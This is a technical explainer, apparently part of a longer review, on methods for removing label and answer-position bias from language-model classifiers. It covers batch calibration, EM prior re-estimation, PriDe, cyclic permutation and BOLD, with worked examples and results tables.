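In the earlier example of a model that favours "circle" over "square", the log-odds averaged 4.0 on real texts and 2.0 on blanks. Suppose the log-odds on real texts are about 5.0 when "circle" is right and 3.0 when "square" is right. The batch average of 4.0 separates the two groups, but the blank-input threshold of 2.0 lies below both.

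This explains why batch calibration rebalanced all of Guo and Yuan's lopsided conditions, while contextual calibration rebalanced only about a third. When they repeated the test with three new pairs of label words, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 lopsided conditions and restored accuracy in 207, without damaging any healthy condition. It also rebalanced nearly every condition in a test with four labels, where contextual calibration failed.

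Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The pattern held for both these and the ordinary models. But the test suited batch calibration, because each set of 200 inputs contained both labels equally often. Guo and Yuan regard the method as a way to locate bias rather than a fix for deployed systems, since it needs the test batch.

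Even with balanced data, batch calibration can fail to balance the answers. *TriCalRAG* tested it on computer logs, half of which contained anomalies. It counted a configuration as degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the logs anomalous. Of 24 configurations, 11 were degenerate without correction and 12 with batch calibration. This can happen when a few extreme scores pull the average away from the rest. If nine inputs have log-odds of 2 and one has −8, the average is 1, and subtracting it still leaves nine of the ten with the same label.

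A better balance doesn't guarantee better probabilities either. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven vision-language models on two sets of safe and unsafe content. Batch calibration improved negative log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, in nine of the 14 model-dataset combinations. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in only five. Asking the question in 15 different wordings and averaging the uncorrected probabilities gave a better negative log-likelihood than batch calibration in all 14, but required 15 times as many queries.

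### When one label is more common

The average prediction reflects both the model's bias and how often each label is correct. If a model's probabilities are accurate, their average over a large batch equals the true label frequencies, and batch calibration then divides out real information about how common each label is. For example, an average of 0.80 for "positive" could come from a biased model classifying an even mix of reviews, or from an unbiased model classifying reviews that are 80% positive.

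In the second case, a review stays positive only if

p / 0.80 > (1 − p) / 0.20

which means that p must exceed 0.80. The unbiased model loses every majority-class prediction that it holds with less than 80% confidence. Here is what that does to 100 reviews with accurate probabilities:

| Reviews | Probability of "positive" | Truly positive | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
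| 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| **100** | **average 0.80** | **80** | **86** | **74** |

The correction lowers accuracy from 86% to 74%, although there was no bias to remove. However, the model now recognises 17 of the 20 reviews in the rare negative class, up from 8, and the average of the two classes' accuracies rises from 69% to 78%. The correction therefore suits a user who cares equally about both classes, but harms one who wants as many correct answers as possible. A user who knows the true class frequencies can multiply them back in, which in this example restores the original predictions exactly.

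The effect of uneven classes on accuracy depends on the method and the data. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) studies a related technique that also assumes roughly even classes and uses an unlabelled batch to refine the model's reference point for each type of sound. The technique's accuracy gain shrank from 4.9 points to 3.1 when the imbalance between classes reached 20 to 1, but it stayed positive at every level tested. This technique doesn't divide by the average prediction, so the result shows only that a method assuming even classes can still help when they are uneven.

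Several systems from 2026 apply the batch method to typed decisions, in which a model returns probabilities over a fixed set of options instead of text. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtain such decisions from ordinary open language models. Their system, AnyJev, keeps a running mean of the model's predictions for each question and each order of the options, and divides the predictions by this mean with a correction strength of α = 0.75. They warn that the correction lowers accuracy when some labels are far more common than others.

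In the 80% example, a strength of α = 0.75 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.74. This keeps some majority-class predictions, but not the 30 reviews at 0.70, which would need a strength of about 0.6 or less. Estimating the prior requires no labels, but α was chosen in a separate test on 230 combinations of model and question with known answers. On the three tasks in the main test, subtracting the prior raised average accuracy by 1.5, 0.7 and 2.9 points when added to a correction for the order of the options.

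Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the problem by using a balanced batch. Their method, RBCorr, averages each answer's log-probability over 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often, then subtracts these averages from the log-probabilities on all other questions. In such a sample, an unbiased model should favour no answer on average. The user needs to know the correct answers to the sample questions to balance them. Larger samples of up to 1,000 questions improved accuracy only marginally.

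The paper compares RBCorr with ordinary batch calibration on datasets with evenly distributed labels. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, with the paper's measure of bias in brackets.

| Dataset | No correction | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes/no) | 59.0% (0.410) | 85.5% (0.103) | 87.9% (0.009) |
| SNLI (three options) | 49.0% (0.333) | 53.3% (0.190) | 54.4% (0.111) |
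| MMLU, science and technology | 52.1% (0.146) | 52.4% (0.113) | 52.3% (0.038) |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5% (0.125) | 52.1% (0.143) | 51.8% (0.064) |

RBCorr left less bias than batch calibration on all four datasets. On the MMLU questions, contextual calibration had lowered this model's accuracy by about ten points or more, while these two methods each changed it by less than one point. Estimating the prior over answer letters from real inputs was therefore much safer than estimating it from blanks. But these datasets meet the assumption of evenly distributed labels by design, so the comparison can't show what happens when that assumption fails.

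*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang et al., 2026) estimates the prior once and then keeps it fixed. It uses Jev, a commercial typed decision model, to classify the cause of an alarm in a water network as a cyberattack, a physical fault, a normal change in operation or a faulty sensor. The prior is Jev's average prediction on 40 unlabelled development cases: 0.302 for a cyberattack, 0.429 for a physical fault, 0.146 for a normal change and 0.121 for a faulty sensor. After the correction, "physical fault" beats "faulty sensor" only if Jev assigns it more than 3.5 times the probability. For comparison, the paper tests a version that re-estimates the prior from the test cases, leaving out the case being classified.

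Fixed and re-estimated priors respond differently when the mix of cases changes. If a heatwave brings a run of unusual but harmless alarms, the re-estimated prior for "normal change" rises, and the correction makes the model less likely to give that answer just when it has become more common. A fixed prior stays the same, but its quality still depends on the development cases. The four causes are also equally common in the test sets, which is unlikely in a real utility.

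### Re-estimating the label frequencies

Sometimes the label frequencies in a new batch are what the user wants to know. The 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, which gave the formula for changed label frequencies, also estimates the new frequencies without labels. It uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two estimates until they agree:

1. Start by assuming that the new frequencies equal the old ones.
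2. Multiply each prediction by the ratio of new to old frequencies and rescale it to sum to 1.
3. Average the adjusted predictions to get a better estimate of the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate barely changes.

For example, a classifier trained on two equally common classes gives "positive" a probability of either 0.90 or 0.10, and it is right 90% of the time for each class. In a new batch, 80% of the inputs are positive. The classifier gives 0.90 to 74% of the inputs and 0.10 to the other 26%, for an average of 0.69. EM's estimates of the share of positives start at 0.50, rise to 0.69, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.79, and converge to the true value of 0.80. Correcting the predictions for that share changes 0.90 to 0.97 and 0.10 to 0.31.

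When a batch is uneven, batch calibration pushes predictions away from the common label because it treats the whole average as bias. EM instead treats any departure from the old frequencies as a real change, so it pushes predictions towards that label. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about whether the label frequencies have changed.

A language model not trained on a task has no old label frequencies to start from. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, instead use the model's average prediction on unlabelled development examples, which they call its implicit prior. They tested this on Jev in October 2026, with five datasets and 50 simulated changes in label frequencies. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

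EM reduced this error by 2.7 points on financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev's confidence was least reliable. The effects on the other three datasets were not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labelled data before running EM worked much better than EM alone. On hate speech, the error under changed frequencies was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 with EM alone and 0.071 with recalibration and EM.

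Iqbal and colleagues found that EM worked better when it started from the model's biased average prediction, or implicit prior, than from the true label frequencies of the development data. On financial news, the error was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 when EM started from the implicit prior and 0.172 when it started from the true frequencies. Jev put only 41.0% of its probability on "neutral", although 59.5% of the development examples were neutral. When EM starts from 59.5%, it treats this existing bias as a change in the data and adjusts for it. Starting from 41.0% limits the correction to what has changed since. For the same reason, EM with the implicit prior leaves the model's label bias in place, and it barely altered Jev's calibration error when the label frequencies stayed the same.

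EM also requires that inputs with a given label look the same before and after the change. Iqbal and colleagues simulated the changes by resampling the test data, which guarantees this. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found that production data may not meet the condition. Its system estimates how many records in a database meet a written criterion, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug because it did not work. The system scores up to 1,000 records with Jev, converts the scores to calibrated probabilities and multiplies the average probability by the number of records in the database.

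Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues found that their estimates of match counts were too high in total, so they tried EM to adjust for how common a match was under each criterion. After the correction, the sum of all estimates was 0.96 times the sum of the true counts, but the median error of an individual estimate rose from 28.7% to 66.7%. Errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled in the total. Where matches seemed rarest, the estimates fell from 1.09 to 0.05 times the true total, while in the group with the highest estimated rates they rose from 0.89 to 1.15 times. The team decided not to deploy the correction.

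They suggest that scores for matching records are distributed differently for each criterion, whereas EM assumes the distribution stays the same. In an extreme case, the old frequency of matches is 0.50 and every record under a new criterion scores 0.30. EM's estimate then drops to 0.30, then to 0.16, and eventually to zero. If every record scores 0.70, the estimate rises to one. Under EM's assumptions, matching records would produce some high scores, so a uniform 0.30 leads to an estimate of no matches, even if 30% of the records do match.

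### A manipulated batch

When a correction depends on a batch, each input can affect the answers to the others. Take a four-option test on which the average prediction is 0.25 per letter, and replace 20% of the batch with inputs written to make the model answer A with near certainty. A's estimated prior becomes

0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.40

and the estimate for each other letter falls to 0.20. Before the manipulation, the correction left every answer alone. Now it subtracts log(0.40/0.20) = ln 2, or 0.69, from A's log-odds against every other letter. As with the same prior in the first worked example, A must be more than twice as probable as each alternative to remain the answer. Smaller shares do less damage:

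| Share of the batch forced to A | Estimated prior for A | Estimated prior for each other letter | Log-odds A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The logarithmic version is more vulnerable to manipulation because extreme predictions affect it more. An input that gives A a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly has log-odds of 8.0 for A over each other letter. If such inputs make up 20% of the batch and the others average zero, the correction lowers A's log-odds by 1.6. A must then be about five times as probable as each alternative to remain the answer. A running estimate reduces the effect if the manipulation stops. In the version that averages probabilities, if the forced inputs make up 20% of the first of ten equal mini-batches and do not appear in the other nine, A's loss falls from 0.69 after the first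 mini-batch to 0.08 after the tenth.

Image classifiers that adapt to each test batch have a similar weakness. Some rescale their internal signals by the batch's mean and spread, so unusual images from one user can change the predictions for another user's images. Contamination can also be accidental, since duplicate questions or a long run of inputs with the same answer shift the average in the same way.

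Later inputs can't distort a prior estimated once from trusted data, as in HydroJEV, but the prior can go out of date. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction made for one setting worked in another, and counted it as a success if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of corrections succeeded when they changed the model or the prompt format, and 22% when they changed the dataset. A fixed prior therefore needs to be re-estimated whenever the model, prompt format or dataset changes.

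## Estimating the prior by reordering the options

The average prediction over a batch mixes the model's bias with how often each answer is correct. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question separates the two. If a model keeps choosing A whichever option is placed there, it must be favouring the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues based PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) on this idea and presented it at ICLR in 2024. The user doesn't need to know any correct answers, and an uneven answer key doesn't distort the estimate, because each correct answer appears at every letter equally often.

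### PriDe step by step

For a test with four options per question, the procedure is:

1. Draw a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Run the model on each sample question in four orders. Each new order moves every option down one letter and brings the last option back to A.
3. For each letter, average its log-probability over the four runs, then apply softmax to the four averages. The result is that question's own prior.
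4. Average the priors of all the sample questions to get the global prior.
5. Run the model once on every remaining question and divide the observed prediction by the global prior.

PriDe skips step 5 for the sample questions. The model has already been run on each of them with the options in four orders, so PriDe averages each option's probability over those runs and picks the option with the highest average.

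For K options, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) counts one run per question, plus K − 1 more for each question in the sample. With four options and a 5% sample, that averages 1.15 runs per question.

### Why the content cancels

Call the contents of the four options w, x, y and z. The four runs place them like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | w | x | y | z |
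| First rotation | z | w | x | y |
| Second rotation | y | z | w | x |
| Third rotation | x | y | z | w |

Every column contains all four contents once. According to the product formula, the log-probability of a letter in one run is

log observed(letter) = log prior(letter) + log belief(content at that letter) − log Z

where Z is the number that makes the four probabilities in that run add up to 1. Averaging over the four runs gives, for the letter A,

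log prior(A) + ¼ · [log belief(w) + log belief(z) + log belief(y) + log belief(x)] − average of log Z

For B, the bracket contains the same four terms in a different order. The bracket and the average of log Z therefore each have the same value for every letter. Softmax removes any amount that all letters share, so only the prior remains.

Suppose a question has two options, the letter prior favours A over B by 2:1, and the model's belief favours content X over content Y by 3:2. With X at A, the odds of A against B are 2·3 to 1·2, or 3:1. With Y at A, they are 2·2 to 1·3, or 4:3. The geometric mean of the two ratios is the square root of 3 · 4/3, which is 2, so the calculation recovers the prior of 2:1.

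As with a batch, averaging plain probabilities is less exact than averaging their logarithms. Averaging plain probabilities would give A a prior of 0.66 instead of 0.67 here, and 0.56 if the belief were 9:1.

Using all 24 orders of four options also cancels the content, as rotations do, because each option's content appears at each letter six times. Zheng and colleagues also tried other sets of four orders in which each option's content appears at each letter once, and got similar results.

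Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested the calculation by adding artificial letter preferences to the logits of open models on MMLU questions. One favoured the early letters, one alternated between letters, one favoured the outer letters over the inner ones, and one favoured A alone. After they re-estimated the prior, PriDe largely removed all four. Because these added preferences fit the product formula by construction, the test supports the method's arithmetic but can't show that a model's own preferences take this form.

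Rotating the options can't reveal a preference for an option's wording. If a model favors the word "positive", that preference moves with the word from letter to letter, so it gets counted as part of the content-based belief. Estimating this bias requires a blank input or a batch of inputs.

### Averaging over the rotations

The same runs can give an answer directly if the user tracks each option across the orders instead of each letter. In the two-option example, the odds of X against Y are 3:1 in the first order and 3:4 in the second. Their geometric mean is 3:2, which is the content-based belief. Cyclic permutation does this for every question in a test. It cancels the letter prior without estimating it, but it needs as many runs per question as there are options.

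Implementations usually average the probabilities rather than their logarithms, as PriDe does for its sample questions. In the example, this gives X a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.60. Zheng and colleagues show that the approximation is good when an option's probability varies little between orders.

*Atlas* (2022) used cyclic permutation before PriDe did, for a language model that retrieves documents to help it answer. The developers had shuffled the options during training to discourage letter preferences, but some bias remained. With no MMLU training examples, the model scored 36.8% on MMLU in the standard order and 48.5% when averaged over all 24 orders. Averaging over only the four rotations gave 47.1% with a sixth of the computation. After the model was trained on more questions, its letter prior was more even and averaging was largely unnecessary.

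Benchmark designers still reorder answer options. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of what language models know about genes, moves each correct answer through every position, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010 runs per model.

Four rotations don't reveal every effect of order, partly because each option keeps the same neighbours except where the list wraps around. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on questions with the options in all 24 orders. Among the questions that kept the same answer through the four rotations, about one in ten got different answers within another balanced set of four orders.

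### What the method assumes

**The derivation assumes that the model's belief about an option does not depend on the order.** Options such as "A and B" or "none of the above" break this assumption because moving them changes what they mean. Zheng and colleagues left out about 3.2% of MMLU's questions for this reason. The assumption also fails, less visibly, if a model's belief in an option rises when the option follows a weak one. The belief then changes from run to run, and the bracketed term in the derivation is no longer the same for every letter.

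**Reordering assumes that the letter prior does not depend on the order of the options.** This can fail if, for example, a model favours the first place only when the option there looks plausible. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of models that return probabilities over a set of options, distinguishes such interactions from a fixed preference for a place. To measure the fixed preference, it gives all the options identical descriptions and assigns the letters to places at random, so any remaining preference can't come from the content.

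In that test, the model Laya assigned the most probable place 1.3 times the probability of the least probable one with three options, and 4.9 times with 12. A prior estimated on short lists may therefore be wrong for long ones. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test with several correct options per question, likewise describes PriDe as a method for questions that all have the same number of options.

**The same average prior is applied to every question**, so it can be too weak for some. In the earlier two-option question, the odds of A against B were 6:2 in one order and 4:3 in the other, so the model answered A both times. Dividing by the question's own prior of 2:1 gives 3:2 and 2:3, and the model chooses X both times. If the global prior is only 6:5, the corrected odds are 5:2 and 10:9, and the model still answers A both times, choosing X in one order and Y in the other.

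A global prior can also be too strong. If the model has no letter bias on a question and favors X by 3:2, it picks X in both orders without correction. Dividing by a global prior of 2:1 changes the odds of A to B to 3:4 when X is option A and 1:3 when X is option B, so the model answers B in both orders.

Ok and colleagues point out that removing each question's exact prior would make the answers agree in every order, apart from ties, if the product formula holds. Removing an average prior shared across questions need not do so, and in their experiments PriDe left the number of questions with order-dependent answers almost unchanged. To estimate each question's own prior, the user would have to run every question in every rotation, and cyclic permutation already gives the answer from those runs.

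### The original results

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and CommonsenseQA, using 20 models from 2023. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo and members of the llama, vicuna and falcon families. OpenAI did not provide probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per question and used the frequencies instead. The table gives average changes in percentage points for prompts without example questions.

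| Method | Runs per question | Recall spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the letters | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| PriDe, 80% sample | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 | +4.1 |
| Cyclic permutation | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | +4.9 |

With a 5% sample, PriDe reduced recall spread on ARC about two thirds as much as cyclic permutation did, but raised accuracy less than a quarter as much. It took 15% more computation than an uncorrected run. The results were similar on CommonsenseQA, where PriDe lowered the recall spread by 6.9 points and raised accuracy by 1.7, while cyclic permutation lowered the spread by 11.2 and raised accuracy by 7.9. Zheng and colleagues didn't try averaging over all orders on CommonsenseQA because its questions have five options, which would have required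 120 runs per question.

PriDe's accuracy rises with the sample size mainly because more questions get the averaged answers. If dividing by the global prior adds 1.0 point on MMLU and averaging over rotations adds 4.9, a 40% sample should add 0.4 · 4.9 + 0.6 · 1.0, or 2.6 points, and an 80% sample should add 4.1. These match the reported gains exactly, so a better prior estimate can have added little. The prior estimates were stable on MMLU for samples between 2% and 20%, or roughly 270 to 2,700 questions.

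The averages hide large differences between models. These are the MMLU results for five of them, with a 5% sample for PriDe:

| Model | Recall spread: before | PriDe | Cyclic | Accuracy: before | PriDe | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 35.8% | 40.2% | 46.6% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 59.4% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 53.1% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
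| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 67.2% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 64.0% | 64.3% | 66.6% |

PriDe greatly reduced bias in llama-2-7B but slightly increased it in llama-2-70B. On ARC, it raised the larger model's recall spread from 2.3 to 5.2. With so little bias to remove, an error in the estimated prior can easily outweigh the benefit. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors usually correlated strongly with recall for each letter but sometimes differed in scale. They suspect this happens when a model's probabilities don't match how often it is right. In those cases, a different correction strength might help.

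Accuracy gains were smaller when the prompt contained five worked examples. In that setting, PriDe with a 5% sample added an average of 0.7 points on MMLU and ARC and 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. Researchers still compare newer methods with PriDe, including the one in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which trains models to give the same answer whatever the order of the options.

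### Which answers changed

Dividing by the global prior changed 11.8% of llama-30B's answers on MMLU. Of these changes, 31.4% replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 25.2% did the reverse, and 43.4% replaced one wrong answer with another. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong in all 20 models, but only narrowly for llama-2-70B (31.8% to 30.3%).

As the margin rule predicts, most of the changed answers were ones in which the model had low confidence. On the changed questions, llama-30B had given its chosen letter an average probability of 0.31, compared with 0.50 over all questions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the figures were 0.46 and 0.86. About three quarters of llama-30B's new answers had ranked second before the correction, as had about 95% of gpt-3.5-turbo's. The pattern was weaker in llama-2-7B, which had a much stronger letter bias, and fewer than half of its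 new answers had ranked second.

Cyclic permutation changed 24.6% of llama-30B's answers, about twice as many as PriDe, and 15.1% of gpt-3.5-turbo's, compared with 4.0% for PriDe. It also changed answers that the models had given with higher confidence. Its correction can differ from question to question, so it can correct errors that are too large for one global shift.

### Using the prior on other subjects

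Zheng and colleagues tested whether a prior estimated on one set of questions can be used on another. They used five domains: MMLU's four subject groups (science and technology, social science, humanities and other subjects) and ARC. They estimated a prior from 5% of the questions in one domain and applied it to each of the others. The priors still reduced the bias reasonably well, which fits their observation that a model tends to favour similar letters across subjects. Accuracy fell slightly when the domains were far apart, such as when they applied a prior from the humanities to ARC. They recommend estimating the prior again before the subject matter changes, since this takes little compute.

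Only 22% of Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections still worked on a different dataset, but their datasets included yes/no and three-way tasks as well as four-option exams. A prior is more likely to transfer between exams that use the same option letters and layout.

The prompt also has to stay the same between estimating the prior and subtracting it. Llama-30B tended to avoid option C without worked examples and favoured it with five. Zheng and colleagues also found that priors transferred slightly less well between domains when the prompt included five examples. Each subject has its own examples, which can add their own bias.

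## Estimating the prior from attacked inputs

BOLD (Bias Optimisation Leveraging Decomposition) removes part of the question, whereas PriDe only reorders the options. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2024; presented at ACL in July 2025) introduced BOLD for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each question consists of a video, the question text and the option texts, and answering it should require all three. If one is missing, an unbiased model should give every option the same probability, so any differences between the probabilities can serve as an estimate of the answer prior.

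### The three attacks

Each attack removes one part and leaves the rest of the input alone:

- The video attack replaces every frame with a black one.
- The question attack replaces the question with an empty string.
- The options attack deletes the option texts and keeps only their names.

Loginova and colleagues label the options a0, a1, a2 and so on because these names are less common than A, B and C, which should reduce token bias.

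Like contextual calibration, the method relies on the argument that a model's prediction equals its prior when the input gives no reason to prefer any option. Attacked inputs keep more of the real input than a placeholder such as "N/A" does, so they can also reveal a preference that appears only when the prompt contains a video or a list of plausible answers.

The tested models included Video-LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. On STAR, a set of four-option questions about short indoor videos, each option is correct about a quarter of the time. Video-LLaVA chose a1 for 67% of the unaltered questions. It chose a1 for 67% without the video, 53% without the question and 99% without the option texts. Its accuracy was 79.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to a1 and 12.0% when they moved every correct answer to a2.

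### From attacked predictions to a correction

BOLD turns the three attacked predictions into one global prior:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions. The main results use half of the dataset.
2. Run the model on each sample question three times, once for each attack.
3. For each option, add up its three probabilities, then apply softmax to the sums. The result is that question's own prior.
4. Average the priors of all the sample questions to get the global prior.
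5. Divide the observed prediction for every question in the dataset by the global prior.

As a formula, step 3 is

prior(y) = softmax[ P(y | no video) + P(y | no question) + P(y | no option texts) ]

Video-LLaVA's answers on STAR give a rough example. The model samples each answer from its probabilities, so the share of questions on which it chose an option approximates that option's average probability. The table treats these shares as if they were the attacked predictions for a single question.

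| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the video | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Without the question | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Without the option texts | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.53 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Prior after softmax | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Dividing by this prior lowers the log-odds of a1 by 1.7 against a0, 2.0 against a2 and 2.1 against a3.

With half of the questions in the sample, BOLD needs an average of 2.5 runs per question. Cyclic permutation needs four on a four-option test, and PriDe needs 1.15 with a 5% sample. The published results compare BOLD with the uncorrected models, not with PriDe. A smaller sample would probably be enough, because Video-LLaVA's recall spread on STAR after the correction was 17.4 points with a quarter of the questions in the sample and 18.5 with all of them.

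### How much of the preference the formula removes

BOLD estimates the prior by applying softmax to probabilities, which limits how much bias it can remove. PriDe instead applies softmax to averaged log-probabilities, which turns them back into probabilities. The limit below is calculated from BOLD's published formula; Loginova and colleagues do not report it.

After softmax, the log-odds between two options equals the difference between the numbers that went in. For options i and j, that is

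[P(i | no video) − P(j | no video)] + [P(i | no question) − P(j | no question)] + [P(i | no option texts) − P(j | no option texts)]

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so each bracket is at most 1 and the total is at most 3. No single question's prior can therefore make i more than e³ (about 20) times as probable as j, and neither can the average over questions. So with four options, BOLD's estimated prior for one option never exceeds 0.87, even if the model picks that option with certainty under every attack.

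For example, when the options attack removed the option texts, Video-LLaVA chose a1 about 112 times as often as a0, a log-odds of 4.7. The attack adds only 0.98 to the correction between a1 and a0.

The formula also removes too little of a weak preference when there are more than three options. If each attacked probability is 1/n plus a small deviation, where n is the number of options, the log-odds between two options is about n times the difference between their deviations. Adding three such predictions gives 3 times that difference, so the formula removes about 3/n of the measured preference. That is nearly all of it with three options, three quarters with four and three fifths with five. With two options, the formula would remove too much, about one and a half times the measured preference.

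The next table assumes four options and three attacks that all give the same prediction. "Full subtraction" means subtracting the log of that prediction directly.

| Attacked prediction | Full subtraction | BOLD | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 78% |
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 87% |
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 1.95 | 1.80 | 93% |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4.57 | 2.88 | 63% |

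When the model's preferences are moderate, the loss is small, similar to the effect of using a correction strength slightly below 1. The loss becomes serious when the model almost never picks some of the options, which is also when the bias is most harmful.

Averaging the logarithms of the three attacked predictions before the softmax, as PriDe does with its rotations, would remove the whole measured preference. That would help only if the attacks accurately measured the model's preference on unaltered questions, which they sometimes don't. SeViLA, which was also tested, chose the last option for 85% of STAR questions when the option texts were missing, but for only 29% of the unaltered ones. Subtracting the full preference measured by that attack could create a new bias against the last option, much as contextual calibration did with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. The limit on the correction reduces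 both the harm from a misleading attack and the benefit of an accurate one.

### Results on three video models

Loginova and colleagues tested BOLD on Video-LLaMA, Video-LLaVA and SeViLA, all from 2023. They used STAR and three other datasets. NExT-QA has five options per question and asks mostly about causes and the order of events. The Perception Test has three options and covers physics, memory and abstraction, among other skills. Video-MME has four options and uses YouTube videos up to an hour long.

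The paper's main table gives each change as a percentage of the starting value, which makes some changes look larger than they are. For example, it lists Video-LLaVA's accuracy on STAR as 37.21 with a rise of 7.01%. The starting value was therefore 37.21/1.0701, or 34.77, and the gain was 2.4 percentage points. The table below converts all the changes for plain BOLD to percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall spread before | Recall spread after |
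|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA, NExT-QA | 44.8% | 45.9% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Video-LLaMA, STAR | 36.5% | 37.2% | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Video-LLaMA, Perception Test | 41.4% | 41.9% | 27.1 | 24.1 |
| Video-LLaMA, Video-MME | 32.1% | 32.7% | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Video-LLaVA, NExT-QA | 50.0% | 51.8% | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| Video-LLaVA, STAR | 34.8% | 37.2% | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| Video-LLaVA, Perception Test | 40.7% | 41.6% | 27.5 | 21.8 |
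| Video-LLaVA, Video-MME | 34.3% | 34.7% | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| SeViLA, NExT-QA | 63.9% | 63.9% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| SeViLA, STAR | 46.3% | 46.2% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| SeViLA, Perception Test | 45.3% | 45.3% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| SeViLA, Video-MME | 39.9% | 40.2% | 4.7 | 4.1 |

These baselines are within 0.7 points of those in the paper's separate table of uncorrected accuracy, except for Video-LLaMA on NExT-QA. The separate table lists that accuracy as 40.85%, while two other tables list 44.8%. The 40.85% is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the F1 score printed beside it. The smaller differences also matter, because many of the gains are no larger. Video-LLaMA gained 0.7 points on Video-MME from a baseline of 32.05%, but the gain would be less than 0.1 points from the 32.67% baseline in the separate table.

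BOLD reduced recall spread in all 12 cases and raised accuracy in 11, though by less than 0.1 points in two of them. Video-LLaVA on STAR had the largest accuracy gain and the largest fall in recall spread, but its spread after correction was still 18.3 points, far more than SeViLA's uncorrected spread on any dataset.

Video-LLaMA on NExT-QA improved least among the strongly biased cases. Its recall spread fell by 3.5%, to 23.0 points. The model chose a1 for 38% of the unaltered questions and a4 for 1.4%, and when every correct answer was placed at a4, it answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly. Under the three attacks, it chose a1 47% of the time on average and a4 1.2%, a log-odds of about 3.6 between the two. If these shares are again treated as probabilities, BOLD's formula gives a correction of only 1.4 between the same options. The attacked inputs did reveal the bias, so the formula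 may explain much of the weak result.

SeViLA had little bias to remove. On STAR, BOLD reduced its recall spread from 4.5 to 4.1 and its accuracy by 0.06 points, or about four of the 7,098 questions. Loginova and colleagues take the lower spread as a sign that the corrected answers are more truthful. Both changes are so small that it is safer to conclude that BOLD had little effect on SeViLA.

Letter preferences persist in newer video models of similar size. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tested several of these models on 129 questions about following characters through long videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered A for 65% of them. InternVL2 answered E for 42%, although E was correct for only 24%.

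### Attacked inputs that still have an answer

BOLD's derivation assumes that an attacked input gives no reason to prefer any option, but many attacked inputs do. For example, one NExT-QA question asks how a boy made music from a piano, and one option is "press piano keys". A model can answer this without the video, in which case its confidence in the right option comes from knowledge rather than bias.

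Loginova and colleagues list three conditions a test should meet for the method to work: the options are balanced, they don't depend on each other, and no wrong option is obviously worse than the right one. The piano question breaks the last condition, and they acknowledge that some NExT-QA questions make sense without the video. They also measured how often the models could exploit this.

| Model and dataset | Random guessing | Unaltered | Without the video | Without the question |
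|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeViLA, NExT-QA | 20% | 63.8% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
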